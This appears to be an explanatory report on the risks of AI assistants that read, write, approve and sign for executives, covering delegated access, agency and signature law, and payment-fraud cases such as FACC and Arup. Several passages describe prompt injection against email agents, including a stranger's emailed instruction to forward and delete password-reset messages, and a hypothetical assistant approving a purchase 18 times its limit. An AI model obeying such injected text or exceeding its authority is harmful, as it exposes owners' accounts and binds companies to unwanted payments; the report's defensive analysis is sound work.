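# Executive AI Assistants: What One Agent Holding a Leader's Email, Approvals and Signature Puts at Risk

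## What an executive's AI assistant can read, approve and sign

An executive assistant agent is an AI system that acts for a senior person through that person's email, calendar, files, approvals or signature. The person or body it acts for is its principal. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent carries out tasks in other software, such as sending a reply or booking a room, and it can keep working while its principal sleeps. Secretaries and chiefs of staff have long done most of this work, but organisations usually divided it. A secretary kept the diary, a finance officer released payments and a lawyer reviewed the contract before anyone signed it. An agent can do all of this from one software account.

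On an ordinary Tuesday, an imaginary chief executive of a mid-sized manufacturer has received 140 emails overnight. At seven the AI assistant sends a briefing that mentions nine of them. By half past eight it has moved a lunch and answered a supplier's question about delivery dates, writing from the chief executive's address and in their usual phrasing. At eleven a sales director's $2,300 travel claim comes up for approval in the finance system. The assistant compares the claim with the travel policy and approves it. In the afternoon the company's lawyers send the final text of a warehouse lease. The assistant checks it against the agreed terms, fills in the date and places it in the electronic-signature service, where one more click will commit the company to ten years' rent.

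Nothing went wrong that day, but the chief executive took no part in the travel approval and does not know what the other 131 emails were about.

### Five powers

The assistant's access that day involved five separate powers, which carry quite different risks.

People tend to let an assistant read before they give it other powers, because reading changes nothing. A chief executive's mailbox may hold merger plans, legal advice, salaries and complaints about named members of staff, much of it written by people who never agreed to use an assistant. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, a review of 58 studies, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a connected mailbox exposes the owner's correspondents as well as the owner.

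An assistant that can write in the executive's name can send replies, invitations and instructions. A supplier who receives an answer about delivery dates will plan around it. The effect is stronger inside the company, because staff treat a message from the executive as an order and seldom ask who wrote it.

Approving means saying yes to something another person has prepared, such as an expense, a hire or a purchase. Executives hold this power through their position. The company wants a second person to review the proposal, and it treats the approval as evidence that someone did. If software gives the approval, the company has that evidence whether or not anyone reviewed the proposal. Chen and colleagues found that current assistants tend to organise identity and authority around a single user, which is an awkward fit for authority that the user holds only on the company's behalf.

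Signing a document or releasing money binds the organisation to outsiders. A manager can reverse a mistaken expense approval the next day, but a bank transfer is much harder to get back. If someone else signs for an executive with permission, the law often treats the signature as the executive's own.

The last of the five powers is choosing what the executive sees, by ranking, summarising, postponing or leaving out items. It leaves the least trace because the assistant can use it without sending or approving anything. If the assistant ranks an auditor's warning fortieth and the executive reads only the first nine items, the executive won't see the warning, even though it is still in the mailbox. A human gatekeeper can do this too, but colleagues usually know who the gatekeeper is and can go to the office in person.

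### How an executive hands them over

Long before AI, office mail systems let secretaries work in executives' mailboxes. This is called delegated access, which means that one account or program has permission to use another person's mailbox or systems. Microsoft's Exchange, a mail system common in large organisations, splits it into separate rights. "Full access" lets the delegate open and read the mailbox. "Send on behalf" lets the delegate send messages that show both the delegate's name and the executive's. "Send as" lets the delegate send messages that show only the executive's name. A company can give an AI agent its own account and grant it these rights one at a time, as it would for a new secretary.

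AI products commonly ask for an access token instead of a password. The executive clicks "connect", signs in on Microsoft's or Google's own page, and agrees to a list of what the agent will be able to do (read mail, send mail, edit the calendar). Microsoft or Google then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software attaches to each request. The agent never receives the password, but anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, usually without a password or phone code, until it expires or someone cancels it.

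An assistant's permissions can grow over time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an Outlook add-in that reads across a user's mailbox and calendar. According to its *Release notes* (2026), the company added tools in July 2026 that let Claude send email, manage calendar events and change mailbox settings in Microsoft 365. An administrator has to consent to the wider permissions and switch the tools on before staff can use them.

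A cruder route is for the agent to work inside the executive's own logged-in session. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a browser agent that clicks, types and fills in forms using the logins a person already has. Such an agent can reach approvals and signatures because finance software and signature services are largely websites. A finance system sends each request to an approver according to rank and amount, and shows that person approve and reject buttons, which a program in the same session can press. A signature service typically emails the named signatory a link, and anyone who opens it can sign unless the sender has asked for an extra check, such as a code sent to a phone. An agent with the executive's mailbox and a browser may therefore be able to sign contracts without anyone having decided to allow it.

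Once an executive stops looking at the inbox, an assistant with permission to read the email can also choose what the executive sees, without any separate permission.

### Whose name goes in the record

For the travel claim, the finance system now shows that the chief executive approved $2,300 at 11:04. It has nothing else to record, because it identifies people by their logins and the login was correct. The supplier has an email from the chief executive. If the assistant makes the final click on the lease, the signature service will store the chief executive's name and email address, the time and an IP address.

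A specialist could probably find out more. The internet address might belong to a cloud data centre, the approval might have come two seconds after the request, and a mail provider's technical logs can identify the program that used a token. Auditors, banks and the landlord normally see only a name. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises organisations to keep their own log of an agent's prompts, tool calls and approvals. As the travel claim illustrates, without one the ordinary business record does not show who acted.

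An executive who never saw a payment has trouble proving it, while one who did approve it can blame the assistant. An intruder who gets control of the agent benefits from the same uncertainty about who approved the payment.

Giving the agent its own name largely solves this, and the technology exists. Anthropic's Claude Tag works in public channels on Slack, the office messaging service, as what Fortune (2026) called a visible team member. In its setup guides, Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for each tool Claude Tag connects to. Personal assistants tend not to have a separate identity. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its personal agent as "an extension of you", whereas the specialist agents that OpenAI is piloting with companies get their own identity and credentials.

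### What is on sale in late 2026

Most of the products arrived within a few weeks of each other, and their makers aimed them at professionals or the general public. (Meta has also been building an agent for its own chief executive.)

Meta launched its AI agent, Muse, in September. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the user decides whether Muse can only read email or also send it, and Muse asks the user before it sends a message or buys something. It can log in to services with stored passwords that it cannot see, pay with a one-time card number, and show the user a history of what it has done. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* adds that Muse handles "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, and that Meta expects it to make mistakes.

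OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. By 2 December, dots could also sign in to websites through a password manager, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots were on by default for Enterprise customers, which makes them available to many employees who hadn't sought one out.

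A dot that uses ChatGPT Wallet cannot pay until the user has reviewed the merchant, the items and the total and authorised the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its release notes, dates the feature to 13 November. The scan is a stronger check than a button, which a program in a logged-in session can press without the user. However, Wallet is for consumer purchases by individual subscribers and does not protect a company's own payment system.

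Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) compares it to a digital secretary with access to email, calendar and other apps. It sends a brief each morning, and an automatic filter screens its messages for leaks of sensitive information and checks with the user before important actions. Dotson notes that this early version may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. These are errors in reading, which no approval prompt covers. Google has a rival, Gemini Spark, which it recently renamed "Tasks".

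Smaller firms promise more. Open Executive sells a product under the slogan "An executive, not an assistant", with a starter plan at $100 a month. The software can write from the user's inbox or act under its own name, and the user picks one of three settings: it asks before everything, it does routine things and asks about the rest, or it does everything and reports afterwards. The company recommends the two more cautious settings during set-up. In the company's example of a morning's work, the software approves a marketing campaign in the user's name but holds back a mailing to 40 customers because the amount exceeds its authority.

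The larger companies follow much the same rule, generally letting their assistants read without asking but requiring approval to send or pay. In company workspaces, for example, ChatGPT by default reads from connected apps automatically and asks for approval before actions that could have significant effects outside ChatGPT, expose sensitive data or be hard to undo, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026). Leaving an email out of a summary doesn't count as such an action, so the assistant doesn't ask before doing it.

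### What people actually hand over

The evidence here is a handful of first-hand accounts, mostly from professional technology writers, so it is a poor guide to chief executives in general.

The most detailed account comes from Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*. Siegler has Muse, Dots and Duet each summarise the inbox every morning, and used Muse to build a running checklist of messages that need an answer. At first Siegler still checked the inbox as well, but stopped after a few months. Siegler rejects every reply the agents propose, wanting to know what they are saying "to people in my name", and also finds reviewing the drafts tedious.

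Siegler won't let an assistant write his emails, but he has readily let it choose which ones he sees. That seems natural, since a bad email embarrasses its sender and a missing one goes unnoticed, but it is the riskier choice for someone who runs an organisation. The tedium he finds in reviewing drafts is also a warning about every product that relies on asking first, because a bored user can refuse all the drafts, as he does, or start approving them unread.

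Others hand over more. The journalist Casey Newton tested a dot that declined a radio invitation, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Reynar cites an early tester in OpenAI's launch material whose dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once the tester agreed. In February, months before these products came out, the software author Martin Fowler wrote in *Agentic Email* (2026) that he had heard of "very senior and powerful people" whose agents read all their email and answered some of it unsupervised. So far, agents that approve and sign without human review appear mainly in sales material.

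### Why the combination is dangerous

Fowler's worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. A language model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. The attacker can hide the instruction in a web page, document or message, where a human reader may never notice it. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an instruction stored in those notes can affect later work.

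An email agent is especially exposed because it combines three things that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: it takes in untrusted content, can reach sensitive information and can communicate with the outside world. Anyone who knows the address can email it an instruction to find sensitive information and send it to them. Fowler adds that many services reset passwords by email. In Willison's example, a stranger asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant that complied would let the stranger into the owner's other accounts as well.

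Removing one part of the trifecta reduces the risk. Fowler describes someone who gives the agent read-only access and no internet connection, and has it write proposed replies into a plain text file for a human to check. The file is plain text because formatted text can conceal instructions. Fowler concedes that this agent is far less capable and that some risk remains. For an executive, part of that risk is that the agent still selects what they see, so a hostile email could cause it to leave a warning out of the morning brief. The trifecta also describes only how data is stolen, and an attacker who gets an agent to approve a payment can do damage without any secrets being sent out.

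Account compromise can cause the same harm as prompt injection. An intruder takes control of a real account, rather than imitating it from a lookalike address, and may do so with a stolen password, logged-in session or access token. Prompt injection requires none of these, because the agent stays under its owner's account and follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text it reads.

Organisations have long defended against both through separation of duties, which divides a sensitive transaction so that no single person or system can complete it alone. One employee enters a new supplier, another approves the invoice and a third releases the money, so a thief has to fool or recruit all three. An executive's AI assistant can undo this without breaking any rule in the software. If it prepares a purchase request through an employee's delegated account and then approves it through the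 chief executive's, the finance system records two people and treats the duties as separated.

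## Signing for someone else: a secretary's fraud and the presidential autopen

People have let others sign in their name for centuries, so the law already answers some of the questions that AI assistants raise. Two human cases show where those answers are incomplete: a London secretary's theft of more than £4 million, and a political fight over documents that a machine signed for President Joe Biden.

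### The secretary at Goldman Sachs

Joyti De-Laurey joined the London office of the investment bank Goldman Sachs as a temp in May 1998. She became personal assistant to Jennifer Moses, then to Moses's husband Ron Beller, and finally to Scott Mead, who advised on telecoms mergers. By the time the thefts were discovered in May 2002, she had taken £4,303,259 from their personal accounts.

Her job included paying household bills, organising birthday parties and booking piano lessons, according to The Independent's *Secretary who had a £4m talent for stealing from her super-rich bosses*. She also held a chequebook for Beller and Moses's joint account, as Bowers reported in *Reversal of fortune for the swindling secretary*, and took £1.1 million by repeatedly forging Beller's signature. Mead's money was in a private investment account in New York. Sometimes she forged his signature on a transfer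 order. At other times she added transfer instructions to papers he had already signed, so his real signature appeared on instructions she had written. Bowers reported that she took £3.3 million from Mead, up to £2 million at a time, while The Independent put the total at £3.5 million.

Goldman Sachs ran a wealth management team in New York to take such chores off its senior staff, and De-Laurey sent her orders there. The team seems to have accepted a paper with Mead's signature, sent by his secretary, as an instruction from Mead. A phone call to him before the first large transfer would probably have exposed her. The executives worked long days, travelled constantly and relied on her to handle the personal affairs in which they would have noticed the missing money. In August 2001 Beller found his investment account "one or two million light", but he couldn't trace the money and decided he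 was mistaken. Moses had recommended De-Laurey to Mead as trustworthy.

Mead discovered the thefts by chance. On 1 May 2002 he asked the New York team to make a large donation to Harvard, and they told him he didn't have enough money. The Independent reported that De-Laurey was days away from moving another £2.5 million to Cyprus and that she had secretly copied some of Mead's private emails. By Mead's account, when he had the evidence of the thefts, she asked for a private meeting and said she would hate for things "to get dirty".

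De-Laurey signed a confession, withdrew it, and told the jury that her bosses had let her take the money as a reward for her help. Her defence also suggested that Goldman secretaries commonly forged signatures with their bosses' approval. The jury didn't believe she had permission, and in April 2004 it convicted her on four counts of using a false instrument and 16 of obtaining a money transfer by deception (The Irish Times, *British bank PA guilty of £4.3m fraud*). The judge sentenced her to seven years (Demetriou, 2004, *Goldman Sachs secretary sentenced to seven years in jail*).

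The jury rejected her defence that she had authority, but the paperwork alone could not have disproved it. If a secretary sometimes signs for an executive with permission, the authorised and unauthorised signatures look the same, so the jury had to decide whom to believe.

### A machine that signs for the president

An autopen is a machine that holds a pen and reproduces a person's signature. Harry Truman was reportedly the first president to use the modern version. The Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to "sign it", and in 2005 the White House counsel asked the Justice Department whether a president could do so with an autopen.

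The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a subordinate may affix the president's signature to a bill. The opinion distinguishes the decision to sign, which the president must make personally, from the clerical task of affixing the signature. In 1855, an attorney general had compared the decision to a senator's vote, which nobody else can cast. The subordinate may affix the signature in a different room or country from the president, so long as the president has specifically authorised that signature. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign” Mean?*, President Obama relied on this opinion in 2011 when he planned to have a bill signed while he was abroad.

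The Office based its argument on old cases. In 1701 an English judge held that a man who authorises someone to write his name on a bill of exchange is treated as if he had written it himself. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt let a sick Treasury secretary use a stamp, provided he kept it himself and either applied it or watched someone else do so. Wirt admitted that a stamp was easier to forge than handwriting but thought any ban was up to the legislature. By 1917 the department no longer required the official to be present. A commissioner could let others engrave his signature on farm-loan bonds if the circumstances made it "his own conscious and deliberate act".

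This leaves the problem of proving that the act was deliberate. In 1954, when officials wanted to spare the president from signing every US marshal's commission by hand, the department suggested that he sign one memorandum listing the appointees by name. A machine could then sign the commissions, and anyone who later doubted one could look for the appointee's name in the memorandum.

### The dispute over Biden's autopen

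In his last weeks in office, Biden issued many pardons and commutations (reduced sentences), some of which were signed by autopen. On 28 October 2025, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee published a report on the practice, based on interviews with 14 former aides. The staff concluded that aides had hidden Biden's mental decline and used presidential powers without his direct authorisation, according to a summary from the office of the committee's chair, James Comer, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025).

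The investigators' evidence about the autopen mostly concerned records. Biden's staff put decision memos in a binder for him to sign or initial, and the investigators found unrecorded approvals and gaps in the binder's custody, according to The Post Millennial's *Even Biden's White House staffers did not know who operated the autopen*. The pardons of 19 January 2025, several of them for Biden's relatives, apparently came out of a meeting that left no written record from the time. The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons* reported that the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, approved the use of the autopen verbally and that an aide confirmed it to staff by email. The aide sent that email from Zients's account, with his permission, according to The Federalist's *Oversight Committee Urges DOJ To Probe And ‘Void’ Pardons* (2025). The staff's evidence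 of a decision by the president was therefore an email that an aide wrote under the chief of staff's name.

The Republicans declared autopen actions void unless evidence showed that Biden had taken them, but Fortune (2025) noted that they gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without his knowledge. CBS 58's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’* reports that they cited no direct evidence that anyone else had made the decisions and did not subpoena Biden.

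House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that no witness had supported the claim that staff used the autopen behind Biden's back. Zients had described "many, many meetings" on pardons, and Biden had told the New York Times that he "made every single one" of the clemency decisions. They added that Comer had issued official documents with a digital signature. They also noted that President Trump had said he hadn't signed one of his own proclamations and that "other people handled it".

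One of the disagreements bears closely on AI assistants. Comer argued that a president has to know whom he is pardoning, and that Biden had not considered each of about 1,500 people individually. Biden told the New York Times that for large groups he had approved the criteria and staff had applied them. The Democrats answered that Trump had pardoned more than 1,500 people as a group over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and had later said that reviewing each case would have been cumbersome. An executive who tells an AI assistant to approve every travel claim that meets the policy is also deciding by criteria rather than case by case.

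Trump has gone back and forth on Biden's pardons. In March 2025 he called some of them void but conceded that a court would have to decide, according to Jamaica Observer's *Trump claims to void Biden pardons of his opponents* (2025). That November he announced he was cancelling everything Biden had not signed directly, as Shutt reported in *Trump social media post claims to void Biden orders*, and on 2 December he applied this to pardons. PolitiFact rated that claim false, because the Constitution neither requires a president to sign pardons by hand nor provides a way to overturn them. A president can, however, revoke a predecessor's executive orders no matter how they were signed. In July 2026 Trump said he respected Biden's pardon of the scientist Anthony Fauci and would not challenge it, though he had doubts about how the autopen had been used, according to Charles's *Trump Just Said What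 He Will Do About Biden's Autopen Pardon* (2026). The same month, in the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Statement on Dr. Fauci Pleading the Fifth* (2026), Comer still maintained that actions without clear authorisation should be void.

The Republicans have a good case that the process was careless. Internal emails show Justice Department officials struggling to interpret grants that had bypassed their usual review (Schemmel, 2026, *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*). But careless records don't show that somebody else made the decisions, and American courts normally presume that officials acted properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Biden's case is weaker where the written record is missing, because his defenders have to rely on his word and that of people who worked for him.

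### What shows that the principal decided?

Mead's genuine signature was on transfers he had never chosen, and a president can validly sign a bill without touching it. A signature is therefore rather weak evidence of a decision. Racket News' *Timeline* includes a 2024 federal appeals ruling that clemency doesn't require a signature if there is other proof that the president granted it. The prisoner in that case still lost, because the phone call he relied on did not show that Trump had decided to commute his sentence.

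The 1954 memorandum is a better model. It named each person, the president signed it before anyone used the machine, and it stayed on file. For an AI assistant, the nearest equivalent is an instruction from the executive that identifies the document and the amount, stored where the assistant can't edit it. A general instruction to approve whatever meets the policy shows that the executive chose a rule, but not that they knew about a particular payment.

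The value of even a specific instruction depends on what the executive knew when giving it. When Wirt allowed the stamp, he assumed that the Treasury secretary could see well enough that "one paper cannot be passed upon him for another". An executive who approves a contract after reading only the assistant's three-line summary may not meet that condition. If the summary leaves out a penalty clause, the log will contain a real approval from an executive who didn't know about the clause.

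### When an assistant's approval binds the company

The president's duty to decide personally is unusual. In ordinary business, a principal can delegate the decision as well as the signature, and agency law determines when the agent's acts bind the principal. An agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to believe that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads an outsider dealing with the agent to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. An agent can't create it just by claiming to have authority.

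These rules assume that the agent is a person. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that disown their software. In a 2024 Canadian case cited by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But that case concerned misleading advice to a passenger, so it settles little about contracts. Blycha and colleagues also distinguish technical permission from legal authority. An access token can show that a system let the assistant in, but not whether someone entitled to authorise the purchase had done so.

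US law has covered automated contracts since around 2000. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Its drafters noted that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt. A federal law of 2000, known as E-SIGN, similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition again raises the question of whether the agent had authority.

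Suppose the chief executive of the imaginary manufacturer has told the assistant to approve purchases of up to $10,000. The company's rules let the chief executive approve up to $250,000. A plant manager requests a packaging machine for $180,000. The assistant misreads a note from the finance director and approves the request through the chief executive's login. The purchasing system automatically sends an order to the supplier, which accepts it and starts building the machine.

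The approval alone did not commit the company to anyone outside it, and the company could still have cancelled the purchase before the order went out. The assistant had no actual authority to make the purchase, since the price was 18 times its $10,000 limit. But the supplier had no way of knowing about that limit. It received a normal order from the company's real purchasing system, perhaps like earlier orders the company had paid for. A US court would very probably hold the company to the contract, whether it relied on apparent authority or treated the software as the company's tool. Proving that no human had reviewed the purchase wouldn't help the company.

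Saying that the assistant made a mistake usually wouldn't help either. A company can generally escape a contract over its own mistake only if the other side knew or should have known about it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. The outcome could change if the company had told the supplier that orders above $10,000 needed a named person's written confirmation, because the supplier couldn't then reasonably rely on the order alone. A supplier that had tricked the assistant with hidden instructions couldn't rely on the order either. If a stranger had sent the order from a lookalike address, the company would normally owe nothing, because it had done nothing to make the order seem genuine.

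If the chief executive learns the facts and lets the company take delivery, the company has probably ratified the purchase, which means it has adopted the act as its own after the event.

### Signatures and statements that stay personal

EU law pays more attention to how a person signs. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, a court can't reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic, so even a click on an emailed link may count. An "advanced" signature must also identify the signatory and reveal any later change to the document. The signatory, who has to be a human being, must be able to use the secret data that creates the signature under their sole control, with a high level of confidence.

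If an assistant can use the executive's signing key, or read the codes that unlock it, it is hard to show that the executive has sole control of the key. The executive could argue that the assistant is a tool under their control, like a signing app, but that argument is weaker if the assistant chose when to sign. If the signature lost its advanced status, the other party would have weaker proof, though the contract wouldn't automatically be cancelled. The loss could invalidate the contract where the law requires a higher grade of signature. The same regulation lets a company use an electronic seal to confirm a document's origin and integrity in the company's own name. For routine documents that software issues, using a seal would be more honest than using a chief executive's signature.

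Leaders must perform some acts themselves, whatever the technology. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, doesn't let directors vote by proxy at board meetings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. The securities regulator's rules forbid anyone to sign for them under a power of attorney. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

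An assistant can check the figures for the report and prepare the certification. But if the officer hasn't read the report and lets the assistant sign, the statement that the officer reviewed the report is false, even if every figure is correct.

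## Payment fraud in a chief executive's name

Joyti De-Laurey could steal from her bosses because she worked beside them. Other criminals operate from abroad, emailing orders in a chief executive's name to an employee who can make payments. This is a common form of business email compromise (BEC), fraud that uses a hacked or imitated business email account to obtain payments or data.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, with losses of $3.046 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. That is up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025. The BEC figures also cover criminals who pose as suppliers or as a home buyer's lawyer, so the share that involves a fake chief executive is unknown. Many victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime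 losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026), so the true losses are probably higher.

### How the fraud works

The fraudster starts by choosing an executive to imitate and an employee who can make payments. The law firm Perkins Coie (2018) describes criminals searching hacked mailboxes, social media and company news to learn how a business operates and who its suppliers are. *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* (Downes, Evangelakos et al.) describes the typical targets as mid-level staff who rarely heard from the executive. These employees don't know how the chief executive normally writes and may not feel able to call and check.

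Next the fraudster needs a believable sender. The easiest method is to put the executive's name in the display field, which mail programs show prominently, and send from an unrelated address. A lookalike domain, with an extra hyphen or a changed letter, can fool a recipient who checks the address. Breaking into the executive's account takes more work, but the message then comes from the real address and the intruder can read earlier correspondence. Criminals have used hacked supplier accounts this way, inserting new bank details into an existing email conversation about a real order.

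The request is usually urgent and confidential. Fraudsters often cite a secret takeover because it explains the large sum and the hurry, and gives the employee a reason not to mention the payment to colleagues. The fake executive often refers the employee to a fake lawyer, who supplies the account numbers, so only a few short emails need to come from the "chief executive".

The company's bank has little reason to object to the transfer, since a real employee has logged in and ordered it. Wire transfers and payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the US network for routine bank payments, made up 86% of the business email compromise (BEC) transactions in the FBI's figures.

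Finally, the criminals disperse the money through accounts held by shell companies or under false names, often in countries that don't cooperate with US investigators. Some account holders are victims too. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri received instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account whose owner had fallen for a different scam and had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The city's bank was able to recall the wire because the receiving bank already knew about the fraud.

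Quick reporting matters a great deal. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion from 3,900 fraud incidents of various kinds, and froze 58% of it. A victim may also still owe the real bill. In January 2026 an Austrian appeal court, the OLG Linz (2026), ruled that a customer had to pay a supplier about €95,000 again after forged bank details in an email exchange had led the customer to pay a fraudster.

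### FACC: one employee held both keys

FACC is an Austrian company that makes aircraft parts for Airbus and Boeing. The fraud against it is unusually well documented because the company later sued its former chief executive, Walter Stephan, and the case reached Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2021), whose decision sets out the facts.

On 22 December 2015 a team leader in the accounts department received an email that appeared to come from Stephan. The writer said FACC was about to take over another company, praised her discretion and put her in charge of the payments. He told her to discuss the matter only with him and a Professor Nürnberger, always by email, and not to phone him or speak to him in person. He said this would satisfy the documentation rules of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. "Nürnberger" rang her the same day. Over 92 emails she agreed to send about €54 million,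 in several payments, to accounts the fraudsters had named.

She had noticed at the start that the addresses behind Stephan's name were not his. They contained the letters "fma", which may have made them look official.

FACC's own accounts did not hold enough money, so she also drew on an export credit line. That required written instructions signed by the head of accounts or a managing director, a rule she had always followed. The fraudsters sent her a document with Stephan's signature, apparently copied from a published financial report. She followed the rule again, but it did not stop the fraud because anyone could download the signature.

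Dual authorisation should have stopped the fraud. Under this rule, a payment takes effect only when two separate parties have approved it. At FACC, two employees were each supposed to enter a code generated with a separate card and PIN. In practice, the team leader kept all the cards and PINs in a folder and made transfers alone. There was no limit on the size of a single transfer. The head of accounts knew about the folder. In 2012 he or she had given payments the lowest of five risk ratings, reasoning that different people carried out each step. The managing directors also believed that the steps were separated, and the auditors had no complaints about the payment process.

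The bank received two valid codes for every transfer, just as it would have from two people.

FACC had also received a warning that autumn, when its finance chief, Minfen Gu, received four emails in Stephan's name asking for transfers. She forwarded them to Stephan and the IT department, which blocked the sender. Nobody told the accounts staff exactly what the emails had said, although the court could not establish that the team leader would have acted differently if someone had.

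The head of finance discovered the payments while closing the December books. FACC announced the fraud on 19 January 2016 and at first put the loss at about €50 million. In May, Reuters (2016) reported that the company had taken a charge of €41.9 million and blocked a further €10.9 million. The blocked money had already reached China when the authorities froze it. FACC did not recover it until March 2025, according to the company's *Fake President Incident* (2025), which gives the sum as €10.8 million.

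Gu lost her post in February 2016. In May the supervisory board dismissed Stephan after concluding that he had "severely violated his duties", as FACC (2016) announced. FACC sued him for €10 million over the payments, which he had not ordered, later raised the claim to €41.9 million, and lost in three courts. Schönborn and Löw (2022), in *Keine Geschäftsführerhaftung bei Cyber-Attacke*, explain that directors have to make sure controls work in practice as well as on paper. But Stephan was responsible for areas such as sales and engineering, and could rely on the finance chief's report that two people approved each payment, since he had no reason to doubt it.

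The Supreme Court also thought that internal controls alone could not prevent this kind of fraud, because it is designed to talk employees into bypassing them. That is partly true, but the fraudsters at FACC had to persuade only one person. If a colleague had held the second card, the team leader would have had to explain the secret takeover to someone who had not spent days exchanging emails with "Stephan". Schönborn and Spadinger (2022), in *Haftung & Prävention*, suggest biometric checks, such as fingerprints, because one employee can't keep another's fingerprint as they can a card.

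### Arup: the fraudsters supplied the confirmation

The British engineering firm Arup lost a similar sum in early 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but the fraudsters then set up a video call where the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. All were AI-generated fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. The security company Cyvatar puts the total at $25.6 million.

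Out-of-band confirmation means checking a request through a channel other than the one it came by. It failed here because the people who sent the message had also arranged the call. The employee did look for confirmation beyond the original message, and seeing several familiar faces on the call must have been persuasive. Phoning the finance chief's usual number would probably have ended the fraud before the first transfer.

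Cyvatar warns that calling to verify no longer works if the voice on the line is fake. This is a serious problem when the fraudster places the call, but much less so when the employee dials a number the company already had on file, because a cloned voice does not give a criminal control of the executive's phone.

Much less is public about Arup's payment rules than about FACC's. It isn't clear whether a second person had to approve the 15 transfers or, if so, whether that person was also deceived.

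### What US regulators found at nine companies

Other companies shared FACC's weaknesses. In October 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, published an investigation of nine companies that had fallen for BEC. They were in a range of industries, including technology, property and energy. Each lost at least $1 million, and together they lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it.

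In extracts published by the compliance site First Reference, the SEC described a company that made 14 wire payments at a fake executive's request over several weeks, losing more than $45 million, before a foreign bank alerted it to the fraud. Another company paid eight invoices worth $1.5 million to a false account over several months and learned of the fraud when the real supplier complained about late payment.

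The SEC investigated whether the victims had themselves broken the law. US listed companies must have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow "management's general or specific authorization". The SEC took no action against the nine victims, but it told other companies to reconsider their controls with this kind of fraud in mind. Perkins Coie cautioned that future victims shouldn't expect the same leniency.

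According to Perkins Coie, the SEC partly blamed the losses on weak procedures for authorising payments and verifying changes to suppliers' details. Some employees had not understood their company's existing controls, and others had missed obvious signs of fraud. At one company, an employee got round a dual-authorisation rule by telling unqualified subordinates to approve the wire transfers. Downes and colleagues explain that the SEC wanted companies to train their staff because of what it called "human vulnerabilities that rendered the control environment ineffective". Mukhi, Collins and Mathison (2018) recommend studying the changes the nine companies made afterwards, including those to payment approvals and checks on suppliers' bank details.

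A standing instruction to an AI assistant to approve whatever meets company policy is also a general authorisation. A competent forger will produce an invoice that meets the policy, and the company will then make a payment that management authorised but did not want.

### A million emails in three days

The fraud at FACC took a great deal of work on a single victim, but criminals can now send reasonably tailored requests to a huge number of companies at once.

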